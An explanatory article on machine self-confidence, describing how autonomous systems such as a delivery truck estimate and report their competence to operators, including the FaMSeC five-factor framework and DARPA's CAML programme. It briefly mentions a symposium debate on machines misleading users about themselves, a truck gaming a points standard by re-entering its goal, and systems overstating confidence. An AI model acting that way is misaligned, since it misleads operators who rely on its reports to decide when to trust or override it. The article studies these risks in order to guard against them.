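# Machine self-confidence: how autonomous systems assess their own competence and report it to operators

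## What machine self-confidence is for

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous system's computed estimate of its own ability to do an assigned task to a stated standard. The system reports this estimate to its operator as a number, a label or a sentence. The operator uses it to decide whether to let the system do the task, take control of the system or cancel the task. Most of the research comes from robotics and aerospace engineering, where the operator is often far from the machine and seldom knows how its software works.

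*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard example in this research, in which an autonomous truck must deliver doughnuts across a road network where a motorcycle gang roams. The gang steals the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. The gang's location is uncertain, though unattended sensors along the roads give some indication. A dispatcher supervises the run but cannot steer the truck and does not know its software in detail. Before the truck leaves, the dispatcher can approve or cancel the run, depending on how likely the truck is to arrive in good time with its cargo.

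### The delivery run as a decision problem

The truck's software needs a model of the task to estimate the truck's prospects. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The states are the possible combinations of the truck's position and the gang's. The actions are the truck's options at each step: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. The transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance doesn't depend on how the truck and the gang reached state s. The rewards are numbers that encode what the user wants. Israelsen and colleagues subtract 100 points for each step on the road, subtract 1,000 if the gang catches the truck and add 1,000 if the truck reaches the goal uncaught.

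A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and a solver is the algorithm that computes the policy. The solver searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

An invented example shows how the best policy depends on the rewards. Suppose the truck can take a short road of three steps with a 20 per cent chance of capture, or a long road of eight steps with a 5 per cent chance. Assuming no discounting and that any capture happens at the end of the road, the short road is worth −300 + 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 300 points on average, and the long road −800 + 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 100. The best policy therefore takes the short road and loses one truck in five. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018)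 uses an earlier version of the problem, in which a ground vehicle escorts a VIP past a pursuer and each step deducts one point instead of 100. With those rewards, the short road is worth 597 points and the long road 892, so the best policy takes the long road. A dispatcher who cares mainly about keeping the truck would consider the first policy poor, although it is optimal for the rewards it was given. Competence therefore has to be judged by a standard from outside the system, because a high score on the system's own rewards is not enough to establish it.

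For a small map, a solver can find the best policy exactly. Value iteration, the textbook method, repeatedly works through every pair of state and action until its estimates stop changing. But the number of pairs grows quickly. A map with 100 positions gives 10,000 joint positions of truck and gang, and a second gang would make it a million, each with five actions to evaluate. Real planners therefore approximate. Monte Carlo tree search, a popular method, simulates possible futures only from the truck's current state. Its answer improves the longer it runs, so a truck with a slow processor or little time at a junction gets a worse plan from the same software.

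The model is an approximation too. An MDP assumes that the software has access to the full state, which here means that the roadside sensors always locate the gang. If they do not, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, which is harder to solve. Israelsen and colleagues use the simpler form for their exposition. They relate the general problem to bounded rationality, the idea that any real reasoner, whether a designer or a system, has limited information and computing power. A designer who has considered how the truck moves and how the gang usually behaves may never have considered how strange weather affects the sensors. When an assumption fails, the chance that the truck performs as designed often drops sharply.

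### Competence, estimate, report and belief

A machine's competence, its estimate of that competence, the report it gives, and the operator's belief are easy to confuse. Suppose that, on tonight's roads, the truck would get through on 60 runs out of 100. That is its competence at this task. The software simulates the trip using a model in which the gang is slower than the real one, and estimates 85 out of 100. This estimate is the machine self-confidence proper. The dispatcher's screen shows the competence report, which reads "good confidence". The dispatcher, who saw the truck arrive safely all last week, takes this to mean that the run is practically safe, a belief far from the actual 60 out of 100.

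A system's competence depends on its setting and the standard it is measured against. Israelsen and colleagues contrast a loose claim, that a truck can navigate city streets with heavy loads in hot weather, with a bounded one, that it can avoid a gang over 80 km while carrying 200 kg of doughnuts at no more than 50 km/h, with its sensors between 0 and 30 °C. Replacing the doughnuts with bread or medical supplies hardly affects the truck's competence, but requiring it to obey every speed limit may affect it a great deal if the designers never planned for that.

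A machine's estimate of its own competence can be wrong even when it is high. Israelsen and colleagues compare this danger to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate their ability. The machine's estimate relies largely on data from its own model of the task, so a bad model can make both the plan and the assessment of it wrong.

Researchers have therefore wanted self-confidence to mean more than a predicted chance of success. The call for a 2015 symposium held by AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, defined it as an agent's overall assessment of its ability to achieve its goals despite uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution. A simulated success rate of 85 per cent is calculated as if the simulator were accurate. Under the symposium's definition, doubts about the simulator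 should count as well, so a system that only runs its model forward and counts the successes does not meet it.

Confidence reports give the operator less information than the system computed. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) gave people sentences such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with five possible grades from "very bad" to "very good". Such a sentence is quick to read, but two runs with quite different chances of success can get the same grade.

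Operators also do not always act on what they believe about a system. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how machines can influence trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) define trust as a psychological state in which someone willingly depends on another party after considering its characteristics, including its competence. They separate this state from the behaviour it leads to, such as accepting a plan or switching the autonomy off. The survey cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match their reports. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to influence the behaviour, which they can observe, rather than the trust itself.

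### Relying too much and too little

Operators can rely on a robot too much or too little. An operator who relies on it too much may push it beyond what it can do, as Conlon and colleagues point out, and losing the robot can end the mission. One who relies on it too little leaves a capable machine idle and does its work by hand. Israelsen and Ahmed call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", terms from Parasuraman and Riley's work on automation. A third term, "abuse", covers the decision to deploy a system where it does not belong. According to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*, people who trust a machine too much leave it unattended for too long, and people who trust it too little spend time watching it that they need for other work.

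Suppose the dispatcher faces ten runs, of which seven would succeed. Approving all ten loses three trucks, and cancelling all ten loses seven deliveries. A useful report makes the dispatcher more willing to approve the seven and less willing to approve the three, whereas a report that makes the dispatcher more trusting in general only replaces missed deliveries with lost trucks. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for using a system when, and only when, it will do well.

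People judge whom to rely on by watching someone do one thing and inferring what else that person can do. This works tolerably well on other people. Eric Frew, an aerospace engineer, gives the driving test as an example in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Solving AI's (over)confidence problem*. An examiner sees a learner handle a few situations, and the licence covers all the others because a person can reason about what the test left out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Israelsen and colleagues quote from a 2023 interview, thinks this habit of "generalizing from a performance to a competence" fails with AI systems.

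An autonomous delivery truck that succeeds in fine weather may still fail in fog. A human driver who can thread through heavy traffic has almost certainly also learned to slow down in fog, but the truck may have one ability without the other. Its good run depended on particular assumptions about the roads, its sensors and the motorcycle gang it had to avoid. Fog may break one of those assumptions, and the record of fine-weather deliveries would not reveal this. A single success may not even show that the truck was good at the task it did, because the gang's motorcycles could have broken down that night and the dispatcher would still see only that the truck arrived. The software has access to the model, plan and simulated results behind the run, which the dispatcher lacks. The case for machine self-confidence rests on using that information, so it is weaker when the model itself is wrong.

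### Before, during and after the run

The dispatcher's question changes over the course of a run. Before departure, the question is whether to send the truck, and the only evidence about this run comes from simulation and earlier runs. During the trip, news may arrive that some roads have closed. The software can then compare the journey so far with the one it predicted, and an operator with the right controls can take over or abort. After the run, an assessment is too late to help that delivery, but it can show whether the truck needs better software or hardware before the next one.

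These assessments draw on different data and work under different limits. A system can run many simulations in the depot because its processor isn't also handling the driving, but the resulting estimate goes out of date as conditions change. Most of the early computational work dealt with the decision before departure. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, say that their framework does too, and that assessment during or after a task might require further measures.

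### From hand-set values to computed ones

The idea goes back to a 2015 paper by Andrew Hutchins, Mary Cummings and colleagues, who proposed that an autonomous system should show its operator a measure of confidence in its own abilities. Conlon and colleagues describe the proposal as a model of the system's sensing, its optimisation and verification, and its action, along with a display called the Trust Annunciator Panel. Human experts judged in advance where each capability might fail and set the panel's indicators to match. This gives the operator the benefit of engineering knowledge, but someone has to repeat the work for every scenario, and a delivery truck will eventually encounter a road network that no expert has assessed.

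Hutchins and Cummings also helped organise the AAAI symposium in November 2015, which sought formal, computable definitions. That year, Ugur Kuter and Christopher Miller described an approach that searched for events that could defeat a plan, then checked how well the system could repair the plan around them. It needed fixed knowledge about the task, so it suited only environments that people already understood well. Participants at the symposium also debated the ethical question of whether a machine should always give an honest assessment of itself, or whether misleading the user might sometimes help (Ahmed, Bello and colleagues, 2016, in *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports*).

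In 2016 Nicholas Sweet, Ahmed, Kuter and Miller published another early study, which Israelsen and Ahmed in 2022 counted with the 2015 papers among ad hoc efforts for niche applications. Matthew Aitken and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder took a more lasting step, also in 2016. They divided self-confidence into five factors: the user's intent, the model, the planner, the likely outcomes and past experience. They also worked out how to compute the outcomes factor. This became Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. The software derives its scores from information it already has from setting up and solving the task, so no expert has to fill in a value for each scenario. The 2018 paper with the VIP escort added a method for judging the planner. By 2022 the group had studied only these two factors in any depth, assuming that the other three were ideal. The long article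 with the doughnut story, dated 2025 in the *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, covers the two in full and discusses how the other three might be computed.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme in January 2019. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) describes the aim as machine-learning systems that continuously assess their own performance in fast-changing situations and report it clearly to their human partners. The programme went beyond the dispatcher's single decision before departure, and it dealt with learned models rather than hand-built ones. A learned system can do well in conditions like those of its training, but according to DARPA's *CAML* page it could not report how complete that training was for a given task, or how likely it was to succeed under particular conditions. The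 agency wanted operators to use this information to choose between machines and to decide how much autonomy to allow them. The Colorado group joined through a $3.9 million grant led by the Draper Laboratory, and the programme has since ended.

Jiangying Zhou, the programme's manager, explained the purpose with a choice between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that in these conditions it can tell a person from an object with 90 per cent accuracy and that it has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 per cent accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. Zhou's point was that the rider can now make an informed choice, but the choice is still difficult because "fewer than 100" could mean nearly 100 attempts or only 20. If the second car made one mistake in about 100 attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would put its true accuracy at roughly 94.5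 per cent or better, and the rider should take that car. If it made only 20 attempts and got them all right, its true accuracy could be as low as 83 per cent by the same calculation.

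## Choosing what kind of assurance to give

The accuracy figures in Zhou's example are competence reports, but a rider choosing between two cars on a rainy night would also notice other things, such as smooth braking, a pleasant voice or a dented door. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, calls all of these "assurances", meaning any property or behaviour of an intelligent system that raises or lowers a user's trust.

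### The trust loop

Israelsen and Ahmed place assurances in a loop that connects what a system can do with what its user does. For the doughnut truck, the loop starts with a capability, such as planning a route. The planning produces assurances, such as a report of "good confidence" or a visibly sensible choice of road. These affect the dispatcher's trust, mainly three beliefs within it: that the truck is competent, that its behaviour is predictable, and that tonight's situation is normal for it. Trust then influences whether the dispatcher approves the run, cancels it or asks for a new plan. The truck acts on that decision, and how the run goes is a further assurance, which affects the dispatcher's trust before the next run.

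An assurance can change one of an operator's beliefs about a system without changing another. A high success rate is evidence of competence, but it does not prepare the dispatcher for a truck that doubles back to avoid the gang, and a surprised dispatcher may abort a run that is going to plan. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore suggest labelling an assurance by its source and its target, as in "planning-competence" or "motion-predictability".

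Because the definition depends on the effect on the user, a system gives assurances whether or not anyone designed them. Israelsen's example is the red camera eye of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The designers might have picked it because it was cheap, but the crew might still find it sinister. Such "implicit" assurances can outweigh the designed ones. A wheeled robot may display an accurate forecast of its own movements and still lose its operator's trust because it has old tyres or a large, dangerous-looking tool on the front. If a designer leaves out the competence report, the dispatcher will still form an opinion of the truck from its tyres and last week's deliveries.

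### Seven classes of designed assurance

Israelsen and Ahmed sort designed assurances into seven classes by how much the system's main functions depend on them. The table lists the classes from most to least integral. The examples are theirs and concern the vehicle that escorts a VIP past a pursuer.

| Class | What the operator gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Behaviour that fits what the user wants | The vehicle learned its policy with a method that avoids dangerous mistakes, and the operator sees it handle risky situations better than older models did |
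| Interpretable models and processes | The decision process itself, in readable form | After an unexpected turn, the operator consults the decision tree that produced it |
| Human-like behaviour | Gestures, mannerisms and other social cues | The vehicle starts towards one road before taking another, a gesture that shows it could not use the first |
| User interaction | A share in the work | The vehicle asks for help, and the operator supplies news of the pursuer's position |
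| Self-assessment | The system's account of its own limits | Before leaving, the vehicle reports high confidence in its planner on a road network it has not seen before |
| Information visualisation | A processed picture of models or results | A panel shows how sensor errors in the current weather could affect the mission |
| User assessment | Raw data or plain performance, for the user to interpret | The speedometer reads high while the vehicle stands still, and a trained operator concludes that its wheels are spinning |

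The order matters to a designer because an integral assurance has to be designed in from the start, while a speedometer display can be added to a finished vehicle. The options at the bottom of the table are easier to add but leave more to the operator. User assessment works for trained crews who can form an accurate understanding of the machine from raw readings, but much less well for the general public.

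Machine self-confidence falls under self-assessment, which divides into methods that account for a system's uncertainty and methods that simplify a complicated process so a person can follow it. Israelsen and Ahmed put the five-factor version in the second group because it condenses an analysis of model, planner and outcomes for a user who may be a novice. They put Hutchins and Cummings's hand-set panel under information visualisation, although the two displays could look identical to the dispatcher.

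### A voice that carries no information

A fluent voice is a hard case for this scheme. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that phoned a business to make a reservation and spoke with pauses and "um". Israelsen and Ahmed list it under human-like behaviour and report that the person who answered did not realise the caller was a machine. The demonstration is weak evidence about reliance, because that person was not deciding whether to give the program a task. People also sometimes prefer a partner that seems to be a machine. In a coin game by Wu and colleagues, which Israelsen and Ahmed cite, players entrusted more coins to an opponent they believed to be an AI than to one they believed to be human, though both were programs.

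If a warm voice does make the dispatcher readier to approve runs, it meets the definition of an assurance, even if it sounds the same before good and bad runs. Seven of the ten runs would succeed, so a dispatcher who approves five at random can expect 3.5 deliveries and 1.5 lost trucks. If the voice raises approvals to eight, the dispatcher can expect 5.6 deliveries and 2.4 lost trucks. Deliveries and losses grow in the same proportion because the voice doesn't help the dispatcher tell good runs from bad ones.

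The seven classes do not separate informative assurances from empty ones, because they sort assurances by their place in the machine. Human-like behaviour, for example, includes both the empty voice and the escort vehicle's informative gesture. The classes also cover only designed assurances, so the voice belongs in the table if the designers chose it to win trust but not if they merely liked the sound, even though the dispatcher hears the same voice either way. A designer also needs to test whether the assurance changes when the system's chance of success changes. A competence report can pass that test, but a badly computed one will fail it, as the voice does.

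### Self-confidence, explanations and proofs

Explanations and formal proofs are the main alternatives to a self-confidence report, and each provides different information. Suppose the truck turns left where the dispatcher expected it to go straight. An explanation would give the reason, which might be that a sensor on the straight road had just detected a motorcycle. The dispatcher needs time to read the explanation and has to assume that the stated reason is the real one. Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish explanations from interpretable models because an explanation produced afterwards may not describe the process that chose the turn, whereas an interpretable model such as a decision tree is that process.

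Explanations also tend to assume that the truck is competent. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of methods that identify a policy's critical states, where a poor action would do the most harm. The dispatcher could use these methods to spot a dangerous junction, but only if the rewards are right and the policy covers all such states. A list of critical junctions also isn't enough to decide whether to send the truck, because the dispatcher needs to know the probability that the run will succeed. If a lost truck costs three times what a delivery earns, the dispatcher should approve a run only when that probability is above 75 per cent.

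A formal proof can show whether the truck's behaviour can ever break a stated rule. An engineer writes the rule in a precise language such as linear temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually", and a program checks it against a model of the system. Some tools go further and build a controller guaranteed to obey the rules. Israelsen and Ahmed describe one by Raman and colleagues that takes instructions in structured English and, if no controller can satisfy them all, identifies which ones cause the failure. They discuss such methods under value alignment. They also distinguish the "hard" assurances that engineers use for certification from the "soft" ones meant to affect a user's trust. Their survey is about the soft kind.

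Proofs are hard to produce because somebody has to translate what the user wants into logic, and the computation grows quickly in complex problems, especially those with random events. On the doughnut run, no plan can guarantee arrival, because the gang's movements are uncertain. The engineer can still prove that the controller never orders a speed above 50 km/h. A proof can at most bound the probability of capture, and that often requires cautious simplifications of the problem.

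A self-confidence report answers the dispatcher's question of whether this run is likely enough to meet the standard. Someone outside the system must supply that standard, and the system needs enough computing time to simulate the run many times. Unlike a proof, the report comes with no guarantee. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks formal performance bounds, and they regard self-confidence and formal analysis as complementary. Both usually depend on a model of the task. If the model underestimates the gang's speed, a proved bound on the chance of capture will be as wrong as the simulated estimate.

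### Three families of self-assessment

A designer who chooses self-assessment must still decide how the system will judge itself. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) sorts the algorithms for doing this into test-based, learning-based and knowledge-based methods.

Test-based methods apply statistical tests to a system's predicted or observed results. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) describes a method in which the user sets a target range for the total reward, and the system estimates at every step the probability of finishing inside it. A learned model first forecasts the distribution of final totals from the current state. The method then corrects this forecast using n separate calibration runs, by checking where each actual result fell within its own forecast. To correct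 the probability of finishing below a value y, it finds y's percentile in the new forecast and counts the k calibration runs whose results fell at a lower percentile in their own forecasts. The corrected probability is k/(n + 1) + 1/(2n + 2). If the truck's model gives a 10 per cent chance of finishing below the user's minimum, but 500 of 2,500 calibration runs ended in the lowest tenth of their forecasts, the corrected chance is 20 per cent.

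Guyer and Dietterich tried this method on a battle from the video game *StarCraft II* and on a simulated river network with an invasive tree, the tamarisk. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 1.3 percentage points on average in the game and 0.4 on the river. These small errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the target range was set to contain 80 per cent of the test outcomes, so a method that always answered "80 per cent" would also have scored well. The estimates did vary between runs, however, and many moved to 0 or 1 by the end. The method's guarantee holds on average over runs, not for each state. It also requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same conditions, and this would not be true if, for example, a gang had faster motorcycles in the new run.

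Learning-based methods estimate a system's competence from experience. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, simulated a campus delivery robot with four levels of autonomy: a person does the action, a person approves it beforehand, a person watches and can override, or the robot acts alone. The robot learns how people respond in each situation and picks the level with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of human help. It needs permission before it tries a level its current rules forbid. When it repeated a single delivery, it sought approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it did 87.5 per cent of them alone and left the rest to a person.

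The robot partly learns its supervisor's opinion. Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the person actually responds, so a supervisor who underrates the robot makes it less competent by definition. The robot's perception also limits what it learns. If it can open push doors but not pull doors, and cannot tell them apart, correct approvals will look random to it and it may settle on a low level of autonomy for both.

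Knowledge-based methods look up what experts have written down. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) gave a small humanoid Nao robot a script for a dance. The script lists what must be true before the dance, its seven steps, the condition that the robot stays standing, and a success probability of 0.9. When asked about its chances, the robot answered 0.9. After one successful dance it answered 0.91667, the average it would get if the original 0.9 counted as five earlier attempts. For an action with no record, the software multiplies the probabilities of the steps, assuming 0.5 for any new basic movement. A dance of seven new movements would therefore start below 1 per cent, however easy they were. Frasca and colleagues acknowledge that the stored figure ignores the surroundings, so an action gets the same probability in an open room as in a cluttered one.

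The families overlap in practice. Israelsen and colleagues describe FaMSeC as mainly test-based, but it also uses a learned model to judge the planner and relies on people to set the competence standard.

### Matching the assurance to the person

A dispatcher who approves runs one at a time needs a self-confidence report before departure, measured against a standard the dispatcher understands. A probability is better than a label because the decision depends on whether the run's chance of success is above a break-even point. Explanations of individual turns come too late for this decision.

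A report made at the depot goes out of date during the trip, so someone who supervises continuously needs later updates. Constant checking, though, defeats the purpose of autonomy. Guyer and Dietterich propose an "autonomy contract", under which the system works alone but must alert the user when its probability of success falls below an agreed level. They mention 0.99 as a possible level. A truck with an 80 per cent chance of arriving would then trigger the alert before it left the depot, so the level has to suit the task. The alert also has to come while the supervisor can still act, for example by sending reinforcements in the game. An explanation is useful then, because the supervisor has to choose a remedy. The right kind of oversight can change within one manoeuvre. In Basich and colleagues' driving example, a car may wait for approval before it edges into the oncoming lane to pass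 an obstacle, but once there it cannot safely stop to wait for an answer, so the person has to be ready to override it.

An engineer who certifies the truck has to vouch for every run within its stated limits, so a report about tonight's delivery is of little use. Proofs suit the rules that must hold whatever the gang does, such as the speed limit, and the engineer needs extensive trials to check the rest. If dispatchers will rely on the truck's competence reports, the engineer must test those too. A truck that reports a 90 per cent chance of arriving but arrives only 60 times in 100 should fail certification, even if the engineer has proved that its controller obeys the rules.

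## Setting the standard and dividing the assessment into five factors

A reported 90 per cent chance of success means little until someone has defined success. FaMSeC therefore starts from a general scheme for judging competence, in which an agent acts in a context and produces outcomes, and an indicator compares those outcomes with a competence standard.

The agent is the truck's decision-making software, including its models, data and approximations. The context is everything else that affects the run. Israelsen and colleagues include the road network, the weather, the sensors and the truck's processor, so the same software on a slower processor is the same agent in a different context. The outcomes can be any results of interest, such as the delivery time, the number of damaged doughnuts or the truck's courtesy to other road users. An evaluator, who could be the dispatcher, the bakery's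 owner or a city official, sets the competence standard. Each would probably choose a different one. The owner might limit the share of damaged doughnuts, and the official might limit the number of police tickets.

Outcomes vary from run to run, so the indicator has to use their probability distribution. Its value rises as the outcomes become more likely to exceed the standard by a wide margin. The idea comes from engineering design, where confidence in a product increases with its safety margins and decreases with uncertainty.

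### Changing only the standard

Suppose the software simulates the delivery 100 times. The truck arrives in four steps in 50 runs and in seven steps in 30, and the gang catches it in the other 20. If the dispatcher requires the truck to arrive uncaught within ten steps, 80 runs meet the standard. With a limit of five steps, 50 runs meet it, and with a limit of three, none do. The truck, its plan, the roads and the gang are the same in all three cases.

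The evaluator can also set the standard in points. Under the usual rewards, the truck scores 1,000 − 100n if it arrives in n steps without being caught. A minimum score of zero, which Israelsen and colleagues call "break even", therefore allows up to ten steps, and a minimum of 500 allows up to five.

An agent that set its own standard could always report high confidence by choosing an easy one, so FaMSeC has an outside evaluator set it. An agent could still exploit a poorly chosen standard. For example, a truck that earned 1,000 points each time it entered its destination could meet any standard stated in points by repeatedly leaving and re-entering. The evaluator also has to know enough to choose well, and Israelsen and colleagues admit that finding people who can do so without bias could be a major undertaking. A dispatcher can easily name a delivery deadline but may not know how closely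 the truck's model should fit its sensor data.

### Five questions about one decision

A system could assess itself by checking every assumption its designers made. Assumption-alignment tracking, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, is a method of this kind. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated system may rest on so many assumptions that checking them all would take more computing than the original task. Designers also cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter, and a broken one may only change the odds of success.

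FaMSeC divides the assessment according to the stages of the decision. The software turns the user's instructions into a description of the task, models the world, computes a policy with a solver and carries out the policy. It may also keep a record of how earlier runs went. Each factor covers one part of this process and needs its own standard.

| Factor | Question | Part of the process | Possible standard |
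|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Has the system understood what the user wants? | The translation of instructions into a task description | The system ranks possible runs as the user would |
| Model validity | Does the model match what the system observes? | The model of the truck, the roads and the gang | A minimum fit between predictions and observations |
| Solver quality | Is the planner good enough for this task and model? | The solver and the policy it produces | A minimum quality compared with a better reference planner |
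| Outcome assessment | Are the likely outcomes good enough? | The predicted results of following the policy | Arrival uncaught within ten steps |
| Past performance | What do earlier, similar tasks suggest? | The record of actual runs | A rule for how much earlier runs should count |

Outcome assessment covers what the truck achieves, which can include how it drives, such as staying at least four junctions away from the gang. The other factors cover how the software reaches its decisions. Israelsen and colleagues do not regard the list as complete, and some tasks need fewer factors. For example, solver quality is irrelevant if the map is small enough for the solver to find the best policy exactly.

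In their 2022 summary, Israelsen and Ahmed call outcome assessment and solver quality "downstream" factors and the others "upstream". The downstream factors are easier to compute because a solver and its simulated runs produce rewards and states that software can count. Choosing which states and rewards to include depends mostly on human judgement, and software has much less to measure there.

### How the factors should respond to changes

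Before choosing any formulas, Israelsen and colleagues list five changes to the delivery task and the direction each factor should move. These are requirements for a good formula, not experimental results.

| Change | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The truck attempts the task for the first time, with a task description that matches the dispatcher's preferences exactly | Intent alignment higher, past performance lower |
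| The dispatcher's preferences are uncertain, and the truck has done badly on this road network before | Intent alignment lower, past performance lower |
| The model divides space and time more finely | Model validity higher |
| The planner simulates more possible futures | Solver quality higher |
| The truck must pass through an extra location far from the goal, or has less time | Outcome assessment lower |

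The past performance score falls both for a truck with no record and for a truck with a bad one. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues distinguished these cases by scoring the new truck 0 and the truck with the bad record below 0, on a scale from −1 to +1. The older version is more useful to a dispatcher, because a new truck may deserve a trial run and a truck that keeps losing its cargo probably does not.

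A single change can also move two factors in opposite directions. Increasing the model's map from 100 positions to 200 raises the number of joint positions of truck and gang from 10,000 to 40,000. The model may then describe the roads better, but the solver has four times as many states, so its plan may get worse unless it gets more computing time. Model validity may not rise, though, because a finer map does not correct a wrong figure for the gang's speed.

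### Intent alignment

Israelsen and colleagues divide intent alignment into coverage and correctness. Coverage is how fully the model includes what is relevant to the task. Correctness is how closely the preferences built into the model match the user's.

Suppose the dispatcher wants the truck to slow down on rough roads so that the doughnuts arrive whole. The truck's five actions include no choice of speed, so no set of rewards can produce this behaviour, and the model fails on coverage. An engineer could fix the coverage by adding slow and fast versions of each action and marking the rough roads on the map. But if the rewards still penalised only delay and capture, the truck would drive fast everywhere, and the model would fail on correctness.

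Researchers already have tools for checking correctness. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a person's rewards from their behaviour, and a system could compare these with its own. The comparison would not test whether the states and actions are correct, so it would not reveal that a speed control was missing.

Coverage has no general measure, and Israelsen and colleagues can only describe some properties that one should have. Adding a relevant state to the model should raise the score, and removing one should lower it. Two models that describe the task equally well should get the same score, even if they are written differently. This is hard to satisfy because any task has infinitely many equivalent descriptions. Measuring coverage would also require identifying the user's goals, including unstated ones. Israelsen and colleagues speculate that language models could help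 by asking users about their goals, or that formal verification could test what a model can express.

A person's corrections can provide a partial test of coverage. A robot that learns from corrections usually considers a fixed set of possible objectives and works out which one best fits what the person does. If the person's real objective is not in the set, even careful tracking of uncertainty fails, because it only compares the available objectives with one another. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot also estimate how well any of its objectives explains the person's input, and use this estimate to decide how to learn from that input. The paper applies the method to a robot arm, with people either demonstrating a movement or pushing the arm while it worked.

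A similar test could work for the truck if the dispatcher reviewed its routes. If the dispatcher kept rejecting routes that were both the fastest and the safest available, no balance between speed and safety would explain the rejections, and the model would probably be missing something. The test would not identify what was missing, and a careless dispatcher could produce the same pattern. The test also needs a history of corrections, so it cannot check the task description before a first run.

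### Past performance

Past performance draws on real attempts, which test the model and the policy together. It can also draw on other tasks and other trucks, so it may reflect facts that nobody built into the model. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to save petrol, either by giving up each chase after a fixed number of steps or by waiting in ambush at places that are hard to escape. The truck's model includes neither tactic. If another company's truck has already met the ambush, the doughnut truck could lower its confidence in routes through those places. Past performance might even override solver quality and model validity, which depend more on the model's predictions.

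The humanoid robot that updated its success rate after each dance used a simple version of this factor, counting only attempts at the same action. For a truck on a new road network, the estimate also depends on how much its runs elsewhere should count. Suppose its simulations predict success on 85 per cent of runs, and engineers treat this prediction as equivalent to 20 real runs, with 17 successes and 3 failures. The truck has also made 20 real runs on another network and succeeded on 12. If those runs count fully, the combined estimate is (17 + 12)/40, or 72.5 per cent. If each counts as half a run, it is (17 + 6)/30, or about 77 per cent, and if they don't count at all, it remains 85 per cent. With the break-even point of 75 per cent from the earlier example, the dispatcher should cancel the run in the first case and approve it in the other two. The decision therefore depends on how similar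 the two networks are, and there is no general way to measure that.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026). They studied how people use performance data about robots that can attempt many household tasks, and needed to pair each of 16 tasks with a similar one. They tried measuring the distance between task descriptions in a language model's internal representation and asking language models directly, but the most consistent method was to have three members of their laboratory label the pairs by hand. A truck cannot use that method while it is on the road.

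In their online study of 112 people, 84 per cent of participants found the robot's record on a similar task useful, and 79 per cent found its estimate for the requested task useful. But only the estimate made their predictions of success or failure more accurate, and those who saw it were right 61.9 per cent of the time. In one example, the robot had succeeded on four out of five attempts at a similar task, but its estimate for moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door was one in five. The estimates were actual success rates on the requested tasks, which the researchers presented as the robot's own forecasts. The study therefore compared an accurate figure for the task itself with a figure for a similar task, and does not show that self-assessment is a better guide than past performance. A computed estimate would usually be less accurate than the one participants saw.

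A system can also draw specific lessons from its earlier failures rather than reduce a varied history to a single success rate. *iAm.md* (2026) describes a robot agent that writes its own code for judging whether it can carry out a request. The agent derived checks from its failures, kept them in this code, and reused them when the request changed. It completed the original request in 50.4 minutes and the changed one in 94.5, but because the requests differed, these times do not show how much the old checks helped.

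### Why some factors depend on others

Outcome assessment depends on solver quality, but not the reverse. Israelsen and colleagues compare solver quality to an athlete's ability and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. A very able athlete may correctly see that the game is lost and be no less able for it. A poor athlete may misjudge the game through inexperience, which makes the forecast unreliable.

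They demonstrated the problem on a road network with several escape routes, where a good policy gives the truck favourable prospects. They then simulated the same delivery with a policy that had not converged, meaning the solver stopped before its calculations had settled. Every simulated run ended with a total below zero, so outcome assessment was −1, the lowest possible score. That score is a correct forecast for a truck that follows this policy. But a dispatcher who saw only the −1 would probably conclude that the roads were too dangerous and cancel the run, when the sensible response would be to give the planner more time. A solver-quality score beside it would indicate that the problem was the unfinished policy.

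Both scores also depend on model validity, because the software obtains them by simulating runs in its model. A low score for model validity should therefore cast doubt on a high score for either of the other two. This gives some protection against overconfidence, but only to the extent that the system can detect faults in its model.

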